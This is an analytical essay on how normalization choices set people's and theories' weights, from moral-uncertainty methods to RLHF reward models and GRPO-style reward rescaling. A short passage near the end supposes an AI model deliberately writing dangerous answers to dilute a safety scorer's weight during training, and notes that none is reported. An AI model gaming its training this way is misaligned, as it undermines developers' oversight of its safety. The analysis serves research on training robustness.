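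Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use probabilities to avoid this problem. Their broad method averages each theory's range or variance over every menu that the decision-maker might face, weighting each menu by its probability. This also helps when an option's value depends on what else is available. In an example from Sen, someone would decline the last apple in a basket but take one if there were two. Taking an apple then has a value on each menu, but no single value to enter in a universal list.

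They prefer the broad method mainly because it allows a decision to matter more on one theory than on another. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a Kantian theory, and faces only two kinds of decision, each with two options.

| | Gap on utilitarianism | Gap on the Kantian theory |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to donate | 10 | 1 |
| Whether to lie | 1 | 10 |

A narrow method follows utilitarianism in both kinds of decision. Under the broad method, if the two kinds are equally likely, both theories have an average range of 5.5. The method then follows the Kantian theory on whether to lie, because 0.4 × 10 is greater than 0.6 × 1, and utilitarianism on whether to donate.

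The outcome now depends on the probabilities instead of the menu. If 96 per cent of the menus are about lying, the average range is 1.36 for utilitarianism and 9.64 for the Kantian theory. Utilitarianism then wins the decision about lying too, by 0.44 to 0.41, although the options in that decision and both theories' evaluations of them are unchanged.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord take these probabilities from the fundamental prior, the credences a person has before taking any evidence into account. If they used the decision-maker's current beliefs instead, the scale would shift as the decision-maker learned and made choices. The fundamental prior stays fixed, so a menu setter can't change it.

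Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now could depend on a prior from the past. He also cites the economist Marcus Pivato's complaint that the probability measure is an ad hoc addition. Both criticisms have force, but Gustafsson's own argument requires constancy, which the fixed prior provides and current beliefs would not.

### Equal say

Even with a fixed prior, one has to choose between range, variance and other measures of spread. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord choose by a principle of equal say, that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. They illustrate it with average and total utilitarianism, which rank outcomes by average and by total well-being. If one equates the two theories' units in a world with one person, total utilitarianism determines the answer to almost every real question about population, whereas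 average utilitarianism does if one equates them in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people.

One objection is that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so a theory that implies little is at stake should have little influence. This objection doesn't apply when the method compares people, so the principle of equal say is easier to defend there. Even for theories, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord don't claim that equal say shows how theories really compare, which they disagree about among themselves. They think it is relevant to how to weigh theories that can't otherwise be compared or that would otherwise have too much influence.

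They make the principle precise in two ways. In the first, a theory that values all options equally has no influence, and any other theory's influence is its distance from the nearest such theory, with its values for the options treated as coordinates. For example, a theory that values three options at 10, 0 and 0 and one that values them at 10, 5 and 0 both have a range of 10, but their ordinary straight-line distances are 8.2 and 7.1. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances. (The paper says that the distance equals the standard deviation, but it is larger by a factor of √n for n options, which doesn't matter on a single menu.) Under other definitions, the distance is proportional to the range or to the mean absolute deviation from the median.

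The second way borrows the idea of voting power. Suppose nobody knows how credence will be divided among theories, and one theory gains a tiny amount of credence. The chance that this reverses a choice between two options is proportional to the gap between them on that theory. The benefit of the reversal, by the theory's own measure, is proportional to the same gap. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the square of the gap, and averaging squared gaps over all pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance. Counting only the chance of a reversal, and not its benefit, gives the mean absolute difference between options.

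This proof assumes that the probability of finding one option on a menu doesn't depend on which others are there. On real menus it does. For example, a town that considers a park is far more likely to consider a library than a declaration of war. Without the assumption, the gaps between options that never appear on the same menu would not count.

### One per cent credence in an absolute rule

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord's strongest case against range normalization concerns Sophie, who can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. She has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory on which every option is either permitted or forbidden, and lying is forbidden. Under broad range normalization, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as moving from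 the top of the utilitarian scale to the bottom is on the utilitarian theory. Saving a family of four is worth only one five-billionth of that scale, so Sophie must not lie, even though she has only 1 per cent credence in the absolutist theory. They find this conclusion incredible.

Lockhart's narrow rule would have given the answer they want, because lying wins by 0.99 to 0.01 when there are only two options. Sophie's case is therefore evidence against using the range with a universal set, but not against using it on every menu.

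They argue that variance does better, because the absolutist theory puts its options at two extremes while most utilitarian options lie close together. How much better depends on the prior. Suppose half of all options are forbidden, which gives the absolutist theory the least weight under variance normalization. Sophie should then lie only if the standard deviation of the utilitarian values is less than about 200 lives. If options that affect ten billion lives have a total probability of more than about 4 in 10¹⁶, the standard deviation is larger than that, and her 1 per cent credence in the absolutist theory again decides the matter. Someone who thinks such options are possible would find it hard to justify a probability that small.

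### A catastrophe that is never on the menu

A wide universal set has a similar effect on people. Suppose almost every menu has two options, and Alice and Bob each rate one at 0 and the other at 10, but disagree about which is better. One menu in a thousand instead has an option they both rate at 10 and a catastrophe, which Alice rates at −100,000 and Bob at −1,000.

| Scale | Alice's spread | Bob's spread | Bob's weight ÷ Alice's |
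|---|---|---|---|
| Range on an ordinary menu | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Average range over all menus | 110 | 11 | 10 |
| Square root of average variance over all menus | 1,581 | 16.7 | 95 |
| Range over the whole set of options | 100,010 | 1,010 | 99 |

Under all three broad scales, Alice counts for much less than Bob in every decision about parks and libraries. Averaging the range over menus limits this imbalance, because a rare catastrophe adds little to the average. Variance limits it much less, since it squares the gap before averaging. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord nevertheless recommend variance, because it is the only measure that both of their accounts of equal say support.

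Alice's weight is low in ordinary decisions because the scale puts most of her influence on the one menu in a thousand that includes the catastrophe. She gains nothing from this, since Bob also wants to avoid the catastrophe. She has little influence on the other 999 menus even if everyone now knows that the catastrophe will never be an option, because the fundamental prior isn't updated on later evidence.

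Greaves and Cotton-Barratt similarly note that the choice shouldn't depend on whether the universal set contains an option that everyone considers worse than another. Leaving such options out of each menu before computing its range would solve the problem in this example. But as with their migraine proposal, the catastrophe would count again if it offered somebody even a slight advantage.

### Measuring the scale and choosing the prior

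To apply a broad scale, one has to know roughly where an option stands among all possible options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concede that people will often have very little idea of this. They answer that their method specifies which choices are correct, and that how people should make choices is a separate question.

This reply may be enough for a single person with moral doubts, but a voting group needs actual weights. One could ask Alice and Bob what risk of the worst possible outcome each would accept to get a park instead of a library. If Alice says one in a hundred million and Bob says one in ten million, Bob's preference counts ten times as much. Few people could tell the two risks apart, so the weights would largely reflect guesses, even if everyone answered sincerely.

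People also have different priors. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept that comparing people would require a single prior for everyone. They point out that differing priors are a problem for any method of adding up preferences. If people disagree about probabilities, society's preferences can't be both coherent and consistent with every unanimous preference, so one has to impose common probabilities anyway.

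But imposing a prior over menus is a bigger step than imposing a common forecast of rainfall. Evidence can correct a bad forecast, and people with different priors usually come to agree as evidence builds up. By definition, evidence cannot change the fundamental prior over menus, so if it gives one person too little weight, that person has too little weight in every later decision.

Whoever sets the prior therefore has more lasting power than whoever sets the menu, though that power is harder to use to influence a particular decision. Even if a panel chose the prior before anyone knew which decisions would come up, its members would still know which groups most dread rare catastrophes, and they could reduce those groups' weight in every decision by treating catastrophes as likely.

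## Which answers annotators compare when AI models are trained

For a question to an AI model, the universal set would contain every answer the model could give. Nobody can judge them all, so developers show annotators a menu of a few answers and use their judgements to predict how people would judge the rest. The choice of answers affects how much each annotator counts, even though nobody rescales the annotators' utilities.

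### How developers fit a reward model

The standard method for training AI models on annotators' comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback. An AI model writes several answers to a question, and an annotator picks the better of two of them. The developer fits a reward model to the pooled choices of many annotators, then trains the AI model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

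The fit usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which also produces the scores on Chatbot Arena. If r(x) is the score of answer x, the model assumes that an annotator prefers x to y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that is 1 point ahead wins 73 per cent of the time. The developer looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

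At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over the list, equals its actual average win rate, because if an answer won more often than predicted, raising its score would improve the fit. Answers with higher scores also have higher predicted averages, so the fitted scores rank the answers by their actual average win rates. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equality back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over the pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

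The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as random variation around a shared view. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when annotators want different things. They proved that pooling the annotators' choices ranks the answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate on a different scale. If the disagreement is only random error of the same kind for every answer, this ranking matches the order of the answers' average utilities, whichever answers are on the list. Otherwise the two orders can differ.

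### Why the list sets the weights

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda count is the average of its percentiles in the annotators' rankings of the list. An annotator's preference for x over y therefore counts in proportion to how many places apart the annotator ranks them. On a list of 11 answers, someone who ranks x first and y last has ten times as much influence on the order of x and y as someone who ranks them next to each other, however strongly either person feels. Adding an answer that falls within everyone's existing range does not change the weights under range normalization, but under the Borda count it gives more weight in comparing x and y to everyone who ranks it between them.

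Their main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, but the low-income minority depends on that information. If 80 per cent of the annotators are high-income, an answer that leaves out the grant beats one that mentions it by 80 to 20, no matter how badly the minority needs the information.

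Pooled choices don't contain enough information to correct this. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) compares two groups of annotators. In the first, everybody picks answer *a* over answer *b* a third of the time. In the second, half the annotators almost never pick *a* and the other half pick it two-thirds of the time. Both groups produce the same pooled data, but the average preference for *b* can be far stronger in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such data, even with unlimited comparisons.

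### Adding one answer

Suppose annotators are divided like the voters in the earlier Borda election with B′. Sixty per cent prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins. The developer then adds C, a clone of B in Tideman's sense, which every annotator ranks just below B. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
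| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | **0.7** |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

B now ranks first, although 60 per cent still prefer A to B. The other 40 per cent now rank A two places below B instead of one, so their preference counts double, and 0.4 × 2 is more than 0.6.

A developer who adds more answers like C can make a much smaller minority prevail. If 90 per cent prefer A and 10 per cent prefer B, nine copies of C put A ten places below B in the minority's rankings, and B wins by an average of 0.91 to 0.90. With eight copies, A and B tie. In the college example, four extra answers would make the answer that mentions the grant win, if the low-income students rank them between the original two and everyone else ranks them last. The extra answers might describe the grant less clearly. Here they help people whose needs the shorter list ignored, but they would help a minority with a trivial preference just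 as much.

With A, B and C on the list, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores predict that annotators prefer B to A 58 per cent of the time, when the actual figure is 40 per cent. The scores alone don't show this reversal, but the developer could notice it by checking the prediction against the direct comparisons of A and B, if there are enough of them.

Training can then turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result of a common training method, which rewards high scores but penalizes the AI model for moving away from its original behaviour. The probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the model initially gives A and B equally often and β is 10. The trained model would give A about 58 times as often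 as B if C were not on the annotators' list, but B about 21 times as often as A if C were on it.

Some developers ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems use this method, which is equivalent to ranking answers by Copeland's rule, which counts the two-way contests each answer wins. In the example, A would beat both B and C and stay first. The method discards the size of each majority, and copying an answer can still change the result when majority preferences form a cycle.

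### Near-copies and how to discount them

AI models often write the same answer in several ways, for instance with the explanations in a different order. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions on the list depends as much on how the developer samples and filters answers as on what people want. Developers can easily merge exact copies but not near-copies.

Procaccia and colleagues adapt independence of clones, a property from voting theory, to this setting. A method is robust to approximate clones if adding an answer sufficiently similar to an existing one gives the two almost the same score and barely changes the other scores. They prove that the standard method lacks this property, using three groups of annotators whose choices are partly random. The first group (40 per cent) ranks the answers a, b, c; the second (30 per cent) ranks them c, a, b; and the third (30 per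 cent) ranks them b, c, a. The table gives each answer's total win rate, including one half for its comparison with itself.

| List | a | b | c | Copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | **1.59** | 1.50 | 1.41 | – |
| a, b, c and a copy of c | 2.04 | **2.14** | 1.91 | 1.91 |

Answer c beats a 55 per cent of the time but loses to b 64 per cent of the time, so adding a copy of c helps b. Majority verdicts would not prevent this, because under Copeland's rule the three answers tie with one win each, and the copy gives b a second win.

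Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer on the list. They illustrate this with a square in which nearby points stand for similar answers. Answers at three of the corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside the third answer reduces the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third answer and its copy have a combined weight of 0.42. The method then ranks answers by their weighted average win rates. They prove that it is robust to approximate clones if annotators value similar answers similarly.

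That condition matters in the example with A, B and C. If A has half the answer space and B and C have a quarter each, B still wins, by 0.575 to 0.55, because everyone consistently prefers B to C. Under the conditions of the theorem, annotators would choose between two nearly identical answers almost at random, and A would win. The weights still limit the effect of copying. In the 90/10 case, if B and its nine copies share half the space equally, A beats B by 0.70 to 0.525.

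The weighted method can also be seen as an estimate of the scores that would result if annotators compared every possible answer. It therefore replaces the menu with the set of all possible answers, which someone has to define. If a developer defines this set with more room for descriptions of food than of art, food gets more weight in every comparison.

Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on the request "Describe Paris". The AI model GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance. It also played three types of annotator with the preferences from the proof, where romance was a, art was b and food was c. Each data set contained 1,000 comparisons. For the second, the researchers added "restaurants" to the three topics, which raised the share of food-related descriptions from a third to a half. This changed the topic with the highest average score from romance to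 art under the standard method, but the averages stayed about the same under the weighted method. The researchers defined the answer space as a cube in the space of numerical features that represent the texts, and they report similar results for other choices.

The experiment shows that the effect still occurs in a real reward model with noisy choices, but little more. An AI model stood in for the annotators, there was only one request, and the researchers chose preferences that form a cycle. They acknowledge that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might not fall into such distinct categories, and that their results don't show how common clones are in practice. Their theorems also assume many comparisons of every pair, whereas real annotators may see each answer only once. The researchers suggest grouping similar answers before fitting the reward model, but the developer would then have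 to decide which answers belong together.

### Lists on which every answer is alike

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence about real lists and points to a different problem. Its survey covered 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests, such as questions about travel. Three of the answers represented the two ends and the middle of a scale of values, and the fourth was the normal answer of one of Meta's Llama models. The two main scales run from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and from economic and physical security, or "survival" values, to self-expression.

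People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers tested 21 AI models on the same requests. In English, the models gave almost only secular and self-expressive answers, which matched 41 per cent of people's preferences. When the researchers drew sets of four answers from a model in the usual way, on average 15 per cent of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30 per cent contained one that reflected survival values. Making the model's word choices more random did not reliably raise these percentages. Another AI model classified the answers and agreed with the researchers' labels on 80 to 91 per cent of the test cases, depending on the language and the scale. This error rate is too low to explain such a one-sided result.

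Annotators who want a religious answer cannot express that preference when all four answers are secular, so their choices reflect only smaller preferences, such as for length or tone. Zhang and colleagues found that four common training methods failed to learn traditional or survival values from such data, even when the answers came from 21 different models. They then asked a single model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60 per cent and the share with a survival answer to 53 per cent, and all four methods learned these preferences better. They used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public data set of 233,319 comparisons.

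Asking for diverse answers doesn't remove the developer's influence, because the Borda count also depends on the mix of answers. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer any traditional answer to any secular one, the rest prefer the reverse, and everyone agrees on the order within each kind. With one traditional and three secular answers, the best secular answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6. With two of each, the best traditional answer wins by 0.73 to 0.6. There is no obvious way to balance the list when a question has a dozen reasonable answers, even though an even split seems natural in this example.

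Developers can avoid scoring answers by their place in a ranking by asking about each answer separately. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three answers to a question as acceptable or not, with three people judging each question. For 79 per cent of the 107 questions, a majority accepted more than one answer. Approval voting does not show which acceptable answer people prefer, but a longer list cannot change an answer's support if people judge each one separately. The researchers still decided what was on the list. They had three AI models write one answer each, meant to express agreement, disagreement and a balanced view, although the answers did not always do so.

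### Annotators who use rating scales differently

Comparisons also don't record how strongly each annotator feels. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) note in *MixDPO* that standard training treats all preferences as equally strong, so weak preferences that appear often in the data can outweigh strong ones that appear rarely. Their method assumes that strength varies between comparisons and uses the data to estimate how much, but it still cannot measure how strongly a particular annotator felt about a particular pair.

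Ratings might supply this information, but people use rating scales in different ways. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that annotators' average scores for aesthetic quality on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and that their share of extreme scores, 1 or 5, ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. If a developer simply averages the ratings, an annotator who gives two answers 1 and 5 has four times as much influence on their order as one who gives them 3 and 4. The annotators agreed more closely when they compared answers in pairs.

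Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied ratings from 0 to 100 in PRISM, a public data set of people's conversations with AI models. Annotators differ in how widely they spread their ratings and in the baseline they start from. Raj predicts each person's rating by multiplying the reward model's score by a personal slope and adding a personal baseline. Because each person's ratings are only a small sample, the method pulls their slope and baseline towards the average, more strongly when they gave fewer ratings. Across 1,394 annotators, the typical prediction error was 23.3 points, 8.58 per cent lower than the 25.5 points from using the same slope and baseline for everyone.

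The correction left the accuracy of predicting which of two answers a person would prefer at 68 per cent, because stretching or shifting a person's scale doesn't change which answer is higher on it. Most of the reduction in error came from the baselines, which cancel out when the same person rates both answers. Only the slope affects a person's effective weight in an average of ratings, so the 8.58 per cent reduction overstates the evidence for unequal weights.

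A developer could normalize with Raj's slopes, dividing each person's ratings by their slope. The list of answers would then affect the outcome again, because each slope depends on which answers the person rated. Pulling the slopes towards the average limits how much a few unusual answers can change someone's weight. But nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether a person who gives many extreme scores has strong feelings or just likes to use the whole scale.

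### Who chooses the answers

Several people influence which answers annotators compare, often without thinking of those answers as a list. Annotators may choose the questions. Procaccia and colleagues mention that crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic could talk to its models about any topic. The developer usually decides which AI models write the answers, how many they write, what instructions they follow and which answers to discard. The models' earlier training also determines which answers are likely to appear.

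Even with a better voting rule, the developer still controls which answers are compared. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes fitting a separate reward model for each annotator and having a "jury" of these models rank the candidate answers. The alternative vote, which is independent of clones, then picks the winner. But in Freedman's demonstration, which uses simulated annotators, an AI model writes the candidates from a prompt that names the moral dimensions on which they should vary, so an answer outside those dimensions cannot win.

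None of these studies documents a developer choosing answers in order to change what the annotators' choices would favour. Procaccia and colleagues mention protection against deliberate manipulation as an advantage of robust methods, but they don't cite a case. A developer has little reason to do this, since it owns the AI model and can change the instructions to annotators or the training itself. The companies on Chatbot Arena, by contrast, need votes that they don't control. A developer has more reason to do it if it wants to claim that its AI model reflects the public's preferences, because the annotators' choices would be genuine and only the list of answers would be biased.

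Outsiders would find this hard to detect, since published comparisons don't show which answers the developer discarded. The one-sided lists that Zhang and colleagues found can arise without anyone intending them. A developer could guard against both problems by publishing its rule for sampling answers before collecting any judgements. It could also refit the reward model with similar answers merged or with a different mix of answers, and report which rankings change.

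## Rescaling rewards within each batch of sampled answers

Once a developer has a reward model, the next step is to train the AI model on its scores, and this step often does use explicit normalization. A widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the Chinese company DeepSeek and its DeepSeekMath model. The AI model writes several answers to one prompt, and a scorer, such as a reward model or an automatic check, scores each of them. GRPO then computes each answer's advantage:

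(answer's score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The group consists of the answers to that prompt. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, and larger advantages have more effect. The rescaling is variance normalization with the sampled answers as the menu. The AI model being trained generates a new menu for every prompt.

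With a single scorer, the division doesn't change the order of the answers to a prompt, because they all share the same divisor, but it does change how much each prompt counts. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, considers groups of eight answers. If one answer is right and seven are wrong, the right one gets an advantage of 2.47 and each of the others gets −0.35. If seven answers have equal scores and the eighth is higher by the smallest possible step, the advantages are again 2.47 and −0.35.

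Small differences in score are often noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the less a prompt's scores vary, the more the division amplifies random error in the training updates. For this reason, some developers only subtract the mean. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of one group with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, which look alike after the division. The researchers instead multiplied the centred scores by a fixed factor of 6, and in one diagnostic run the model improved faster and reached a higher peak.

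### Several scorers at once

Developers often train on several scores, such as correctness, length and safety. If they add the raw scores before applying GRPO, GRPO divides them all by the same number, so their relative weights depend on the raw units. A score that varies widely can then dominate the others.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes rescaling each scorer's rewards separately within the group before adding them. This is narrow variance normalization, with scorers in place of voters. A final step rescales the totals over the whole batch of prompts, which doesn't affect the scorers' relative weights.

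With two answers to a prompt, normalizing each scorer's rewards before adding them amounts to majority rule among the scorers, as it does among voters. If the second answer passes one more test than the first, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71, and if it passes two more, they are −1.41 and 1.41. Adding the rewards first and then normalizing would give −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases.

Liu and colleagues also overstate what GDPO does in one example. Two answers pass only the first test and a third passes only the second, so each has a total of 1. They say GDPO would give these answers non-zero advantages. Each scorer's advantages are non-zero, but the two sets cancel exactly when added.

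### One disastrous answer

Suppose a safety scorer and a helpfulness scorer rate four answers, and the model then writes a fifth, E, that is dangerous and of average helpfulness. The last two columns show the sum of the two normalized scores.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Total without E | Total with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | **0.58** | 0.51 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.9 | −0.13 | **2.27** |
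| D | 1 | 0.4 | −0.49 | −0.69 |
| E | 0 | 0.6 | – | −2.00 |

Without E, the safety scores have a standard deviation of 0.0043, so C's gap of 0.01 is 2.3 standard deviations. This outweighs C's large lead in helpfulness, so training makes C less likely. With E in the group, the standard deviation is 0.399 and the same gap is 0.025 standard deviations. Adding E cuts the safety scorer's effective weight about 92-fold, and training now favours C above all the others.

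These figures use the standard deviation formula that *C-MORAL* (2026), a paper on designing molecules, gives for GDPO. Judging by their numbers, Liu and colleagues use the variant that divides by one less than the number of answers. With that variant, the rescaled gap falls 89-fold, from 2.0 to 0.022.

As with option D in Alice and Bob's vote, the new result may well be better, since a gap of 0.01 could be noise. But if 0.01 stands for an extra one per cent chance of serious harm, adding E obscures a difference that matters. The safety scorer still has influence, but nearly all of it goes toward pushing the model away from E.

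Such groups are not necessarily rare. If one answer in 100 is disastrous, about 15 per cent of groups of 16 contain at least one.

This example is only arithmetic, and none of the papers discussed here tests it with a real safety scorer. Experiments do show the opposite effect, in which a trivial score gains weight because nothing else varies. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), AI agents got a small extra reward in addition to the reward for completing a task. When every attempt in a group failed, the differences came almost entirely from the extra reward, and the division scaled them up to full size. Training collapsed at every setting of the extra reward's coefficient across a tenfold range.

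Dividing by the standard deviation can also change the result of training. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) covers rewards that include a bonus for answers unlike the rest of the group. In calculations, the division shifted the final probability of the best answer by up to 0.19, and trained models came within 0.01 of the predictions. But on a set of opinion questions, it made little difference.

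### How well separate rescaling works

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on models that learned to call software tools, with one score for correctness and one for format. Over five runs with a small model, GDPO averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy and 80.7 per cent correctly formatted answers, against 30.2 and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. GRPO without the division reached 29.3 per cent accuracy but never learned the format, so dropping the division can also do harm.

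In mathematics, answers were scored on correctness and on staying under a length limit. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons (three models on five tests). Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one, which is good but doesn't support the paper's claim of consistent superiority.

Adjusting the weights that developers assign to scorers was an unreliable way to control the results. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the length limit, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length limit being much easier to satisfy than the mathematics.

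The normalization probably contributes. If one answer in 16 is too long, its normalized length score is −3.9, but if half are too long, each of those gets −1. A pass-fail score therefore penalizes a failure most heavily when failures are rare, and has no effect when there are none. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) modifies GDPO to give less weight to scores on which the model has little left to gain.

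### Choosing an answer instead of training

The same rescaling can affect which answer a user sees. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the AI model as it is and chooses among several candidate answers to each prompt. Three reward models score each candidate repeatedly, usually in slightly reworded versions. *DARC* then normalizes each reward model's scores by their mean and standard deviation over all the candidates for that prompt.

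DARC combines the three results with a formula that gives a value between their average and their minimum, depending on a parameter. With the scores in the table above, adding E would change its choice from B to C, whatever the parameter. An added candidate can therefore change the choice even when the method aims for the worst case.

Across 500 prompts judged by the reward models, the most successful version of DARC won 296, tied 168 and lost 36 against the usual method of picking the answer with the highest average score. Zou and colleagues compared complete methods, so these results don't show what the rescaling alone contributes.

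### Normalizing over past rewards

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, study groups of users instead of scorers. Each prompt comes from a user in a cluster of similar people, and the reward measures how well an answer suits that user. One model serves everybody, so training adds up the updates from all clusters. The researchers argue that GRPO's rescaling favours dominant preferences and suppresses rarer ones.

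Their method, P-GRPO, replaces the group's mean and standard deviation with those of all past rewards for the user's cluster. If σ stands for a standard deviation and μ for a mean, the new advantage is

(σ of group ÷ σ of cluster) × GRPO advantage + (μ of group − μ of cluster) ÷ σ of cluster

The second term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the difference between two answers depends only on their rewards and the cluster's past spread. Another answer in the group can affect this difference only by entering the history.

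Wang and colleagues tested P-GRPO on predicting which film a person would watch next, with ten clusters based on age, gender and occupation.

| Method | Reference set | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Answers to the prompt | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Stratified GRPO | The cluster's answers in the current batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| P-GRPO | All the cluster's past answers | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

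The last two rows differ only in whether the method uses the history. Using it raised accuracy by two points but did not narrow the gap between clusters, and the paper gives no significance test for that comparison. The gain over GRPO was statistically significant, but assigning people to clusters at random removed it, so the method depends on whoever defines the clusters.

The evidence that GRPO suppresses minorities is weaker. The gap between clusters shrank by only about one point, and the paper's main numerical illustration doesn't support its conclusion. It uses three clusters in which 90, 10 and 50 per cent of answers pass a test. Under GRPO, the average size of an advantage is 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, and Wang and colleagues say P-GRPO corrects this imbalance. But they calculate these figures from each cluster's long-run mean and standard deviation, which P-GRPO uses, so P-GRPO gives the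 same three numbers. The two methods do differ when all the answers in a group pass or all fail, since GRPO then learns nothing from the group.

A disastrous answer has less effect when the history of scores is long, but it may still matter. Suppose the safety scorer had already scored 10,000 answers, with the same spread as the first four in the example. One score of 0 would still cut the scorer's weight by a factor of 2.5. After a million answers, it would cut the weight by less than 3 per cent. If the history already contained many zeros, one more would hardly matter, but differences of 0.01 between safety scores would have counted for little from the start.

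The reward history also depends on the AI model's own answers, which creates a new distortion. Suppose the rewards for each of two clusters have a standard deviation of 0.1 at any one time. The first cluster's average stays at 0.5, while the second's rises from 0.2 in the first half of training to 0.8 in the second half. Because the model learned to serve the second cluster better, that cluster's standard deviation over the whole history is 0.32, and its effective weight is less than a third of the first's.

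In a moving average, early answers gradually lose their influence, but new ones have more effect. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) uses one to decide how often to train on each prompt, with 90 per cent of the weight on the old estimate of the standard deviation and 10 per cent on the new one. If a developer divided the safety scores by such an average, the group with E would cut the scorer's weight about tenfold, and it would then recover gradually.

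*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes training a medical model with a fixed reference set. The developers compute each scorer's mean and standard deviation once, on a set of reference answers, and keep them for the rest of training. They do this because the statistics otherwise shift rapidly early in training and make it unstable. Fixing them also prevents the model's later answers from changing a scorer's weight.

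However, the developers limit how far a rescaled score can lie from zero, and this limit can hide a severe safety failure. If the first four safety scores were the reference set and the limit were 3 standard deviations, an answer scored 0.98 would get the same rescaled safety score as one scored 0.

### Whether anyone has exploited this

None of these papers reports an AI model writing bad answers to change the scorers' weights. GRPO also gives a model no direct incentive to do so. Each answer's advantage changes only the probability of similar answers, so training penalizes E for being dangerous and doesn't reward it for helping C. To exploit the rescaling, a model would have to understand its training and accept that penalty to influence what it learns from the other answers.

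Developers have also added bad answers to a group for a different purpose. When a model solves a problem every time, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem under GRPO. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, asked the model to write deliberately wrong solutions to such problems and put two of them in each group of eight. Compared with standard GRPO, this raised the average score on eight tests from 28.9 to 31.5 for one model and from 38.7 to 41.2 for a larger one.

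They also tried adding zero rewards to the calculation without writing any wrong answers. With eight correct answers, adding two zeros gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.5, and adding three gives 0.61. Three zeros helped the smaller model, but the larger model did worse than with standard GRPO in both cases.

Yang and colleagues used a single pass-fail score, so they had no other scorer whose weight they could reduce. With several scorers, the same technique would change the balance between them, even if the developer only wanted to recover lost training data. None of the papers reports a developer doing this to favour one scorer. Changing the scorers' assigned weights would be easier, but adding a deliberately bad answer would shift the balance without changing the published weights.
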